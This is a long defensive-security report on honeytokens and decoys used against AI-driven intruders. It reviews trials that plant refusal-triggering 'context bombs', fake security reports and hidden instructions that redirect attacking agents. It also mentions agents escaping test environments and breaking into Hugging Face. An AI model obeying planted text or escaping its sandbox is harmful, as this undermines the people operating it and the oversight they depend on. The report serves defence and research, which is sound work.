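*Hacking the Hackers* concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps, but its own figures offer some evidence against this. Within each company's model family, newer versions took the bait less often. Claude Opus 4.6 took it 92% of the time, Opus 4.7 77% and Opus 4.8 73%, while GPT-5.4 took it 82% of the time and GPT-5.5 72%. Differences between companies' models can easily hide this trend.

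Horizon3.ai also repeated the test of whether a decoy draws attention away from a real risk. The effect was 22% in people and 9.9% in models, and the result for models was not statistically significant. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), an outside reading of the study, explains that a model can go after the decoy and the real weakness together, whereas a person under time pressure has to choose.

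These choices on paper leave out most of what decides whether a honeytoken gives early warning. Each model answered one prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory. Marking a line did not use a credential, trigger an alarm or take up time. A live agent also chooses what to try first, and if it finds a working key at once, it may never get to the bait, as happened when Ghifiardi's agent ignored every decoy beside a real leak. The questionnaire can show that bait looks attractive to a model, but it cannot measure lead time because it includes no critical action.

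### Whether it helps to announce decoys

In the June trial, Tracebit told some agents in their instructions that they might face deception. According to Cox, these agents were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. hrbrmstr reports a large drop for Claude Opus 4.7 in particular. This appears to contradict *Honeyquest for LLMs*, in which models that suspected a trap usually attacked it. Horizon3.ai's researchers noticed the conflict and called for a study to find its cause, which could be the test environment, the prompts or the decoys.

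The results conflict partly because the trials made different comparisons. Horizon3.ai asked every model to mark traps, so it had no group that was unaware there might be some. Its result shows that suspecting a particular line seldom stopped a model from attacking it. Tracebit compared warned agents with unwarned ones and measured how far they got.

Both results could be true of the same agent. Suppose that 95 of 100 unwarned agents touch a decoy and 50 gain full control of the account. Of another 100 agents that are warned, 95 also touch a decoy, but only 10 gain control. The warning would seem to have no effect in a trial that counted only touches, even though it cut account takeovers fivefold. Datadog Security Labs says that warned agents still set off decoys, which fits this pattern, but it gives no figures.

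The Tularosa study tested the same question on people. It assigned 130 professional penetration testers to four groups, two on a network with decoys and two on a network without them. In each pair, the researchers told one group that deception might be present. According to the summary in *Rouxii* (2026), a paper on attacking agents, the testers who were told this made less progress and spent more effort, even when they could not reliably tell which items were decoys.

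People and agents may slow down for different reasons when warned about decoys. A human tester may check each item before using it for fear of being caught. An agent may treat the warning as an instruction to be careful, since it comes from the same prompt that sets its task. The agent might then do less without being any better at recognising decoys. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

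OpenAI gave similar advice at the Black Hat conference in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It recommended using honeytokens to make an agent unsure whether a credential will work or start an investigation. "Uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker," the speaker said, according to Tracebit's newsletter. OpenAI has first-hand experience of such agents, but its advice is not a measured result. The advice relies on agents acting on their doubts. Tularosa supports this for people and the June trial supports it for agents, but the models in the Horizon3.ai study mostly did not act on theirs.

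Cox points out that defenders do not write the prompt that an intruder gives to an agent. They can write text that the agent will read once it is inside, such as a notice on an internal wiki. An agent may not give such a notice the same weight as its own instructions, so the June result may not hold for notices. If a notice made agents avoid anything suspicious, they could also avoid the honeytokens, and the defender would get no alarm.

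### Text meant to stop an agent

An ordinary honeytoken alerts defenders to an intruder but does not stop it. Since 2024, several researchers have tried to make decoys also disrupt intruding agents by filling them with text that interferes with the model reading it. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces the idea to papers from late 2024. Reworr and Volkov used such text to make attacking agents reveal themselves, Pasquini and colleagues used it to make them sabotage their own work, and Heckel and Weller showed that it could interrupt an attack. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky added decoys that exploit weaknesses of language models, for example by drawing an agent into a loop.

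Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), the report on the July trial, uses a narrower method. Many models refuse to continue when they meet certain dangerous or forbidden topics. A "context bomb" is a short text on such a topic, which the defender stores as the value of a decoy secret. It works as follows:

1. The agent lists the secrets in the account and opens the decoy.
2. The text becomes part of the context, the material from which the model works out its next step.
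3. The model refuses to go on, or a filter run by the company that hosts the model blocks the request.
4. Meanwhile, AWS logs the read, and the alarm goes off whether or not the agent stopped.

The topics that work depend on the model. Texts on sensitive biological subjects stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Texts in Chinese on politically sensitive subjects worked best against Chinese models hosted by Chinese companies. Tracebit avoided texts about hacking, because an agent that has broken in has already shown that it will hack.

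A text that stops a model in a short conversation often fails to stop it in the middle of an attack. By then the agent may have read tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and a few forbidden lines are a tiny part of that. Tracebit therefore screened its texts in a small simulated account, where agents found them during routine maintenance. It discarded most of them and used the rest in the full test.

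For that test the company built an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten deliberate attack routes. Each of the five models started with the access key of an identity with few permissions. Their instructions were to explore the account fully, stay unnoticed where possible, and achieve as much as they could without destroying anything. The account had no decoys in the baseline condition and one decoy secret containing a context bomb in the other.

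| Result, averaged over the models | Baseline | With a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Agent became an administrator | 57% | 5% |
| Agent became an administrator and secured lasting access | 36% | 1% |
| Agent completed at least one route of attack | 91% | 15% |
| Routes completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |

Opus 4.8 became an administrator in 93% of its baseline runs and in none of its other runs. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but its share of runs with a completed route still fell from 80% to 22%. Every agent that completed a route in an account with the decoy also raised an alarm, though Tracebit does not claim that the alarm always came before the damage.

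The 152 runs cover five models in two conditions, or about 15 runs per combination if Tracebit divided them evenly. With no successes in 15 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as 20%, but that uncertainty is small compared with a fall from 93%. More importantly, Tracebit never tested a decoy secret with ordinary contents, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the decoy and its text. The text probably caused most of the drop, since an agent that opens a worthless secret would normally carry on.

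The instructions also helped the defender, because an agent told to explore the whole account will open most of its secrets, while one told to fetch a single database might find the password and leave before it reads the decoy. Some agents in the July trial completed a minor attack route before reading the decoy, depending on where they started looking.

Stopping an agent also leaves the intruder with access to the account, because they still have the stolen key and can start another agent. The defender has gained an alarm and some time, but still needs to revoke the real credential.

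### Text meant to waste an agent's time

For its October trial, *Making attacking agents pay*, Tracebit extended the name "context bomb" to nine techniques. Most give an attacking agent false or tedious work instead of relying, as before, on a model's refusal to discuss a topic. One leaves encrypted files that the agent can crack in stages, another is a recovery service that answers slowly, and a third is a fake security report that labels the account's real weak points as decoys. One of the nine tries to persuade the agent to describe its access and plans.

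Seven models tried each of the nine techniques alone, all nine together, and a baseline account. Each model had about ten runs in each of these 11 set-ups, for a total of 773. A run could last up to two hours and counted as a success if the agent completed at least one of nine objectives, such as reading protected data, running its own code or gaining more permissions.

The baseline account already contained Tracebit's standard decoys, but agents still succeeded in 70 of 71 runs. Nobody was responding to the alarms, so ordinary honeytokens did not prevent the damage. With all nine techniques added, agents succeeded in 13 of 70 runs.

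| Model | Baseline runs with a success | Runs with a success against all nine techniques |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek together | 39 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Astra, Claude Opus and GLM together | 31 of 31 | 13 of 30 |
| of which Astra | | 8 of 10 |
| of which Claude Opus | | 3 of 10 |
| of which GLM | | 2 of 10 |

Astra alone accounts for most of the successes. Ten runs are too few to rank the top models reliably. By the method used earlier for Ghifiardi's results, Astra's true success rate could lie between 49% and 94%, and Claude Opus's between 11% and 60%. But the gap between Astra and the four models that never succeeded is much too wide to be chance. Tracebit also reports that more capable models were harder to deceive.

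In July the company had found the opposite, with the strongest agents losing the most. The difference may be due to the texts used. The July texts relied on safety training, which was evidently thorough in Claude Opus and Gemini, the strongest attackers in that trial. Most of the October techniques rely on the agent making a mistake of judgement, such as believing a false report or continuing with pointless work, and better models should make fewer such mistakes. If so, the October techniques will become somewhat less effective as models improve, and the July ones will work only as long as attackers use models that refuse.

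The fake report alone reduced successful runs across GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40. Some of these agents accepted its warnings and stopped early, leaving real weaknesses untouched. This partly answers Cox's point about prompts, because it shows a defender can announce decoys to an agent through the account. However, the announcement was false and pointed to particular targets, so a general notice that decoys exist might be much less effective.

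For early warning, slowing agents down may matter more than reducing the number that succeed. Within five minutes, agents had reached an objective in more than half of the baseline runs but in none of the 70 runs with all nine techniques. If an alarm took five minutes to arrive, an agent that touched a decoy at the very start of one of those 70 runs would not yet have reached an objective. Tracebit calls its five-minute figures exploratory.

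A trap can be useful even if the agent eventually succeeds. GLM reached an objective in all ten runs with the encrypted files, just as it had without them, but it took 31.2 minutes on average, compared with 4.0 minutes in the baseline. The extra 27 minutes would give an engineer time to read the alarm and disable a credential.

Tracebit also says that the techniques made each completed objective 23 times as expensive for the attacker, raising the average model cost from $1.33 to $31.10. This calculation excludes GPT-5.6 Cyber, for which the company lacked complete costs, and covers the other six models. It divides total spending by the number of completed objectives, so the figure rises when agents fail as well as when they spend more. Spending per run rose less, to between 1.6 and 3.9 times its earlier level, depending on the model. Astra's average cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77,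 and its average run lengthened from 9 minutes to 81. Few serious attackers would give up over an extra $16 per run, and Tracebit acknowledges that some have plenty of money and time and can run many attempts at once.

### Runs and models that the figures leave out

In July, Tracebit dropped runs that failed for reasons it considered unrelated, such as an unavailable model or a context that grew too long. In October, it also dropped runs that ended in a refusal or were blocked by the company hosting the model. Excluding them is stricter than counting them as successes for the defence, but it means the figures describe only agents that were willing and able to attack.

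Exclusions alone are unlikely to explain the October result. Even if Tracebit had left out 30 further runs with the combined techniques, and all of them would have succeeded, including them would have brought the rate to 43 in 100, less than half of the baseline's 70 in 71. For a single model with ten runs, however, a few exclusions could make a large difference.

Tracebit was also limited in which models it could test. Anthropic had given it an exception that allowed Claude Opus to carry out attacks, but the exception did not cover Anthropic's Fable model, whose safeguards made the July test impossible. Tracebit could not reliably test OpenAI's models then either. The exception for hacking evidently left Claude Opus's other refusals in place, so a text on biology could still stop it.

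Some attackers use models without such refusals. Anyone with the files of an open model can remove much of its safety training and run it on their own machine, where no hosting company filters the requests. Text that relies on the model to refuse may then have no effect. As of July, Tracebit had not tested such models. Techniques that waste an agent's time might still work because they do not depend on a refusal, but they have not been tested on these models either.

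In the questionnaire, two open models adapted for security work, WhiteRabbitNeo and Foundation-Sec, rarely mentioned traps in their reasoning but took the bait 72% and 63% of the time. This limited evidence suggests that ordinary honeytokens could still raise an alarm against such models, even where a context bomb fails to stop them. hrbrmstr notes that Horizon3.ai's researchers want to include more models adapted for attacks, because such training can strongly affect the results.

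Any text meant to influence a model may also lose its effect. According to *Say Shibboleth*, developers increasingly design models and the software around them to resist instructions hidden in what the models read. The paper also warns that attacking agents can recognise decoys and avoid them. Tracebit expects new models to be trained on its research, and says it will have to keep testing and changing its traps.

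Nobody outside Tracebit appears to have repeated any of its three trials. The company built the test account, designed the decoys, scored the runs and sells the resulting product. Cox announced the July findings on 13 July, and four days later Smith announced context bombs as a product for AWS customers. Tracebit has published its July texts, so other researchers could test them in their own accounts. The nearest independent evidence is Ghifiardi's small trial, in which decoys added detection but prevented no thefts beyond those that closing the leak already prevented.

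### Harm to the organisation's own agents

If an organisation's own agent touches a honeytoken by mistake, someone has to spend an hour checking. A context bomb can also stop that agent in the middle of its work. Suppose a company uses Claude to review every secret in its store each night. A text designed to stop Claude would end the review at the decoy and leave the remaining secrets unchecked. It could also stop an agent that opens the decoy while investigating the alarm.

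Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect only models the company does not use. A company that relies on Claude could plant texts meant for Chinese models. This would protect its own agents, but the texts would not stop an intruder who also uses Claude. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that attackers were using Claude.

Placement also reduces the risk. An agent repairing one program usually needs one secret and requests it by name, while an intruder is more likely to open every secret in the store. A company could therefore keep context bombs out of any store that its own agents read in full and use ordinary honeytokens there, which still raise the alarm without interrupting anyone's work.

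An engineer may also open the secret and be alarmed to find material on dangerous biology. Tracebit recommends encoding the text so that people can't read it at a glance. In early tests, models still decoded it and stopped in about 90% of cases.

The fake security report carries a different risk because it contains a false statement about real systems. An engineer or agent looking for weaknesses to repair could believe the statement and leave those weaknesses unrepaired. The security team would have to tell the people responsible for repairs that the report is fake, and keep it away from the agents that help them.

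## Testing and maintaining honeytokens

If a company's honeytokens have raised no alarm for a year, there may have been no intruders, or the alarms may have stopped working months ago. The company can find out only by touching the honeytokens on purpose, and it needs two tests. In an alarm test, the company touches every honeytoken on a schedule and measures how long the alert takes to reach someone. In a blind test, it has a red team (people who act as intruders) or a test agent pursue a goal, and checks whether they touch a honeytoken before they reach it.

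### The alarm test

At the online shop, a program outside the production account could work through the register of honeytokens. For each one, it does the following:

1. It fetches any planted credential from the place given in the register, not from a saved copy. If the file or secret has disappeared, the test fails at once.
2. It touches the honeytoken as an intruder would, for example by making an identity check with a planted key or trying to assume a decoy role.
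3. It notes the time of the touch and waits for the alarm at the paging service.
4. It records when the alarm arrived and, if the test includes a person, when that person acknowledged it.

Most tests can stop at the paging service so that they don't wake anyone. A few times a year, the alarm should go through to whoever is on call, including at night, because the automatic tests would pass even if that person never noticed the page.

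Muting alarms from the test program would be as risky as muting those from a backup tool. It is safer to let every alarm through and have the program close only those that match a touch it has just made. Tests also change AWS's record of when someone last used a key or opened a secret, so the separate last-used check has to allow for them.

When a test fails, the point where the trail ends suggests the cause:

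| How far the touch got | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The honeytoken was not in its place | Someone deleted or overwrote it |
| The cloud did not recognise the key | Someone disabled or deleted the key |
| The request went through, but the audit log has no record | Logging is off for that kind of event |
| The log has a record, but no alarm followed | The rule is off, or the register is out of date |
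| The alarm went out, but nobody acknowledged it | The message goes to the wrong person or place |

How often to test depends on how long the company can accept being without an alarm. Suppose the part of the route that all honeytokens share, such as the EventBridge rule, breaks at random once every two years on average, and the team repairs it as soon as a test fails. With *λ* breaks a year and *T* years between tests, the route is broken for this share of the time:

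1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*)) / (*λT*).

| Time between tests | Share of the time without a working alarm |
|---|---|
| One year | 21% |
| Three months | 6% |
| One month | 2% |
| One day | 0.07% |

Honeytokens in the same account and region share an alert route, so the shop can test that route by using one of them each day. Testing the rest monthly will find faults that affect only a single honeytoken.

### The blind test

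The red team or test agent starts from a foothold that a real intruder might gain, such as the role of the shop's web server. The shop asks it to copy the customer data without telling it where the decoys are. A referee who knows where they are can stop the run. To protect real customers, the shop can put a harmless marked record in the database and count reaching it as the critical action.

A test agent needs stricter limits than a human tester because it may escape from its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did. It is safest in a copy of the account with no connection to other systems. But a copy will probably lack the forgotten credentials and untidy permissions that shape an intruder's path in the real account. The shop could therefore run agents in the copy as often as it likes and hire a human red team to test the real account once a year. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure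 Security Agency (CISA) also recommends testing decoys by imitating attackers, according to *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using* (Zorz, 2026).

For each run, the team records the first touch, the delivery of the alarm and the critical action, all timed from the start. It also has to record the runs in which nobody touched anything. Five invented runs show why:

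| Run | First touch | Alarm delivered | Critical action | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 min | 7 min | 15 min | 8 min |
| 2 | 9 min | 14 min | 12 min | −2 min |
| 3 | None | None | 6 min | No alarm |
| 4 | 5 min | 10 min | None | Does not apply |
| 5 | 3 min | None | 20 min | No alarm |

The agent reached the customer data in four runs, and the shop had a warning in time in only one of them. The average lead time of three minutes makes this look like a success because only runs 1 and 2 have a lead time to average.

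The runs also point to different fixes. In run 3 the agent never met a decoy, so the shop should put one nearer the foothold. In run 5 the agent touched a decoy but the alarm failed, a fault the alarm test should have found. For run 2, the shop needs either a decoy the agent would reach sooner or a faster alarm.

Multiplying the results of the two tests gives a rough estimate of the chance of detecting an intruder. If agents touch a honeytoken in 14 of 20 runs and 95% of touches raise an alarm, the chance is 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. Raising the alarm's reliability to 99% would add less than three percentage points. Moving the honeytokens so that agents touch them in 17 of 20 runs would raise the chance to about 81%.

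### How many drills are enough

Suppose the shop carries out 20 alarm tests and every alarm arrives. If the true chance of a miss is *p*, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The highest miss rate that would still produce such a run of luck 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

So even after 20 perfect drills, the alarm may be failing up to about one time in seven. This is a one-sided 95% limit. The same calculation shows how many drills the shop needs for a tighter limit:

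| Drills without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss in 20 drills raises the limit from 14% to 22%, and the shop would need 93 drills in total, with no more than one miss, to lower it to 5%.

A small sample of drills can also miss slow alarms. If 5% of alarms take more than ten minutes, 20 drills have a 64% chance of including at least one slow alarm.

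These figures assume that the drills are independent. If the shop touches 59 honeytokens in the same minute, it tests each decoy but tests the route they share only once. Blind tests have the same problem, because 59 runs with the same model, prompt and foothold may all follow the same path. Their 5% limit would then apply only to that kind of intruder, not to one who starts from a developer's laptop.

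Agents can repeat a test 59 times, which a human red team could hardly do. Astra's baseline cost in Tracebit's October trial was $5.55 in model fees per run. At that rate, 59 runs would cost about $330, not counting the work of building and resetting the test account.

### How honeytokens fail without anyone noticing

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran trials of decoys with 121 organisations and found that badly configured tools may "fail to detect threats or lead to a false sense of security", according to ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics as the key to*. The agency added that companies have to keep adjusting their decoys as their networks change. Companies lose decoys for ordinary reasons, but no published figures appear to show how many a company typically loses in a year.

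Many companies describe their cloud resources in code and rebuild them from it. A decoy that an engineer added by hand is not in the code, so a rebuilt cluster will not have it. A decoy profile in a settings file disappears when the next deployment overwrites the file. Routine cleanup can also remove decoys. A company that deletes every access key unused for 90 days will delete its honeytoken keys too, unless it tests their alarms monthly, because each test counts as a use.

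The alarm can also fail while the decoy stays in place. Someone cutting the logging bill may switch off the only log that records access to the decoy. After a reorganisation, alarms may still go to a former employee's mailbox or an abandoned chat channel. If the person who planted the key has left, the engineer who receives the alarm "report-export used" may close it because they don't know what it means. ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* recommends that alarms include enough context to act on and go somewhere responders check.

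The simplest protection against rebuilding is to define the decoys in the same code as everything else. In Terraform, the shop's decoy secret takes three lines:

```
resource "aws_secretsmanager_secret" "report_export" {
  name = "prod/report-export/aws"
}
```

The Terraform code creates an empty secret, and a separate program then adds the planted key. If the code contained the key, Terraform would normally save a second copy in its records, and an alarm would no longer identify a single place where the intruder could have found it. The code also should not label the secret as a decoy.

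A program can then check every night that the honeytokens are still there:

```
for each place that should have a honeytoken:
    if the register lists none, create one and add it
    if the listed one is missing or disabled,
        find out who removed it, then replace it
    if its log or its alarm rule is off, page the security team

for each honeytoken in the register:
    if its owner has left the company, assign a new one
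```

The program should list the decoy secrets without reading their values, so that the check doesn't trigger an alarm. It should start from the places that need protection rather than from the register, because otherwise a new cluster that nobody has registered would never get a decoy. If a honeytoken is missing, the audit log should be checked before the program replaces it, since an intruder may have deleted it. The old key should stay in the register, and remain active if possible, in case an intruder copied it before it disappeared.

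Only a few people should be able to read the register. A team or an on-call rota is a better owner than a named engineer, because the register should never depend on one person. When someone with access leaves, the company should consider moving the most important decoys, because that person still knows where they are.

### Making decoys fit their surroundings

Intruders can recognise decoys that do not fit their surroundings. Defenders can reduce this risk by creating decoys with the same code and naming rules as the real resources around them, varying the decoys from place to place, and renewing them when the company renames its services or changes how it stores credentials. However, TechRadar's *The evolution of cyber deception* points out that a decoy that copies real infrastructure too closely can reveal how the company organises and names its systems.

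The shop can easily test its decoy names by showing engineers from another team ten entries from the secret store, one of them a decoy, and asking each engineer to pick out the fake. An engineer who guesses has a 10% chance of being right. If 6 of 20 engineers find the decoy, its name is probably giving it away, because guessing would produce a result at least that high only about 1% of the time.

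Writing convincing decoys by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) had language models write seven kinds of honeytoken, including log files and honeywords, which are false passwords stored beside a real one. A program picked out the real password 15.15% of the time when the language models wrote the honeywords, compared with 29.29% when an older method generated them.

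Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, presents a generator that works from a profile of the organisation, including its domain, services, databases and teams. It uses fixed rules and sends nothing to an outside model, so the company's names stay inside the company. Weinberg tested it on eight types of honeytoken for four invented organisations. This gave 32 decoys, which he compared with 32 made from generic templates. A program gave each decoy a believability score between 0 and 1:

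*B* = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × fit + 0.2 × statistics + 0.3 × human acceptance.

"Fit" measures how well the text matches the organisation's profile, and "statistics" how closely its values resemble those of real credentials.

| Measure | Templates | PHANTOM |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.842 | 0.876 |
| Fit with the organisation | 0.396 | 0.705 |
| Statistics | 0.638 | 0.740 |
| Human acceptance | 6.2% | 100% |
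| Believability score *B* | 0.576 | 0.778 |
| Resistance to three simulated scanners | 0.609 | 0.870 |

The 100% figure comes from a believability score, not from people looking at the decoys. Weinberg counted a decoy as fooling a person if it scored at least 0.65. All 32 PHANTOM decoys did, as did two of the 32 templates. Weinberg leaves a study with security professionals for future work.

The table's figures do not quite fit the formula either. Putting the averages into it gives 0.83 for PHANTOM and 0.43 for the templates, instead of 0.78 and 0.58. This is probably because the formula uses a separate estimate of human acceptance, which the table does not show.

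PHANTOM's decoys score better on fit largely because the generator inserts names from the organisation's profile and the scoring program gives higher scores to decoys that contain them. The difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance, but it shows only that the generator works as Weinberg designed it. He did not score any real credentials, so we also don't know whether they would pass.

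The scanner result is harder to interpret. Weinberg modelled his scanners partly on tools such as TruffleHog, and counts a honeytoken as successful if they are unlikely to flag it. But thieves use those tools too, as in Grafana's first break-in, and might never try a honeytoken that the tools missed. PHANTOM also fills its AWS keys with random characters, so a defender would have to replace them with genuine keys.

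The evaluation therefore does not show that PHANTOM would deceive real intruders. A blind test could show this by putting both kinds of decoy in one account and counting which kind people and agents touched. Human judges did evaluate HoneyGen, an earlier generator of false database records that Reti and colleagues describe, and could not tell its records from real ones.

Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* reports that Sysdig, a cloud security vendor, tested a decoy on real intruders. The company put a file in a vulnerable container with an instruction for any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Every AI-driven intruder that Sysdig tracked did so. A human intruder opened the file twice, recognised the bait and avoided it. The article does not give the number of intruders, and a hidden instruction is not the same as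 a planted key, but the result fits Horizon3.ai's finding that models usually attacked the lines they had themselves described as traps. Defenders may gain more against agents by putting decoys where agents will meet them than by perfecting the decoys' appearance, which probably matters more against people.

### Cost and adoption

Cloud fees for honeytokens are small, and most of the cost is staff time. Suppose a company with 200 honeytokens spends two hours a month on upkeep, 16 hours a year on a blind test and two hours a year on false alarms, for a total of 42 hours a year. If the honeytokens detect 0.14 intrusions a year, as in the earlier example, the company spends 300 hours per detection. At $100 an hour, the honeytokens pay for themselves if an early alarm saves more than $30,000 per intrusion on average.

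TechTarget notes that upkeep grows with the number of decoys unless the company automates it. MITRE, which publishes a framework for planning deception, says in *Engage for Decision Makers* that deception technologies are not "fire and forget".

Companies have long treated decoys as optional, in large part because decoys demand their attention. In 2018, Forrester analyst Josh Zelonis said decoy products had met a lukewarm reception because they were one more thing on the network to deal with. Larger security companies later bought several specialist vendors and made decoys a feature of other products. That makes decoys easier to install, but someone still has to respond to the alarms.

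Attacking agents have made early warning more valuable, but they have also given security teams more urgent work. A 2026 briefing on AI-driven attacks from the Cloud Security Alliance, the training organisation SANS and others recommended honeytokens but ranked deception ninth of 11 actions. It recommended that companies start on deception within 90 days and on most of the critical actions within a week.

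Official guidance also leaves the choice to the organisation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a control for decoys, SC-26, in SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security measures. In the fifth revision, NIST changed the control's title from "Honeypots" to "Decoys", which suits honeytokens better (Open Security Architecture, *SC-26 Decoys*). But according to UpGuard's *SC-26*, the control is in none of the baselines, the sets of controls NIST recommends as a starting point. In May 2026 NIST also put decoys among its stricter requirements for protecting sensitive government information, but it does not expect federal agencies to select all of them (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*).

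CISA published its first detailed guide to decoys on 16 September 2026. The guide is voluntary and meant for small and medium-sized organisations and for beginners. It rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high. It recommends putting decoys in the most valuable areas, comparing them with the techniques that attackers are likely to use, and continually improving them through tests. MeriTalk's *CISA Issues Guidance for Deploying Cyber Decoys* describes an example in which a water company lists its systems and existing alarms, then looks for likely attacks that it could not detect. One is the theft of cloud backups, which a decoy could help detect.

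The NCSC's trials could have supplied the evidence that such guidance lacks. UKAuthority's *NCSC collects evidence on cyber deception* lists the trials' three questions: how well decoys reveal existing break-ins, how well they reveal new ones over time, and whether attackers behave differently when they know that decoys are in use across the country. The findings in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* do not include a count of break-ins that decoys revealed. They concern inconsistent terminology, the risks of poor configuration and a shortage of impartial advice. Most participants believed that decoys could be valuable, but the agency found that results were hard to measure. *Beyond Guesswork* (Kahlhofer and Krieger, 2026) likewise calls the methods for measuring deception underdeveloped.

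Secrecy adds to the shortage of evidence. In the trials, 90% of organisations said they would rather not announce their use of decoys, so many successes and failures probably never become public. Companies could publish the results of their blind tests without revealing where any decoy is.

The NCSC's plans include two million honeytokens. If each is harmlessly touched once a century on average, as assumed earlier, they would raise 20,000 false alarms a year. If 1% broke each year, 20,000 would stop working, and without regular tests their owners would not know which.
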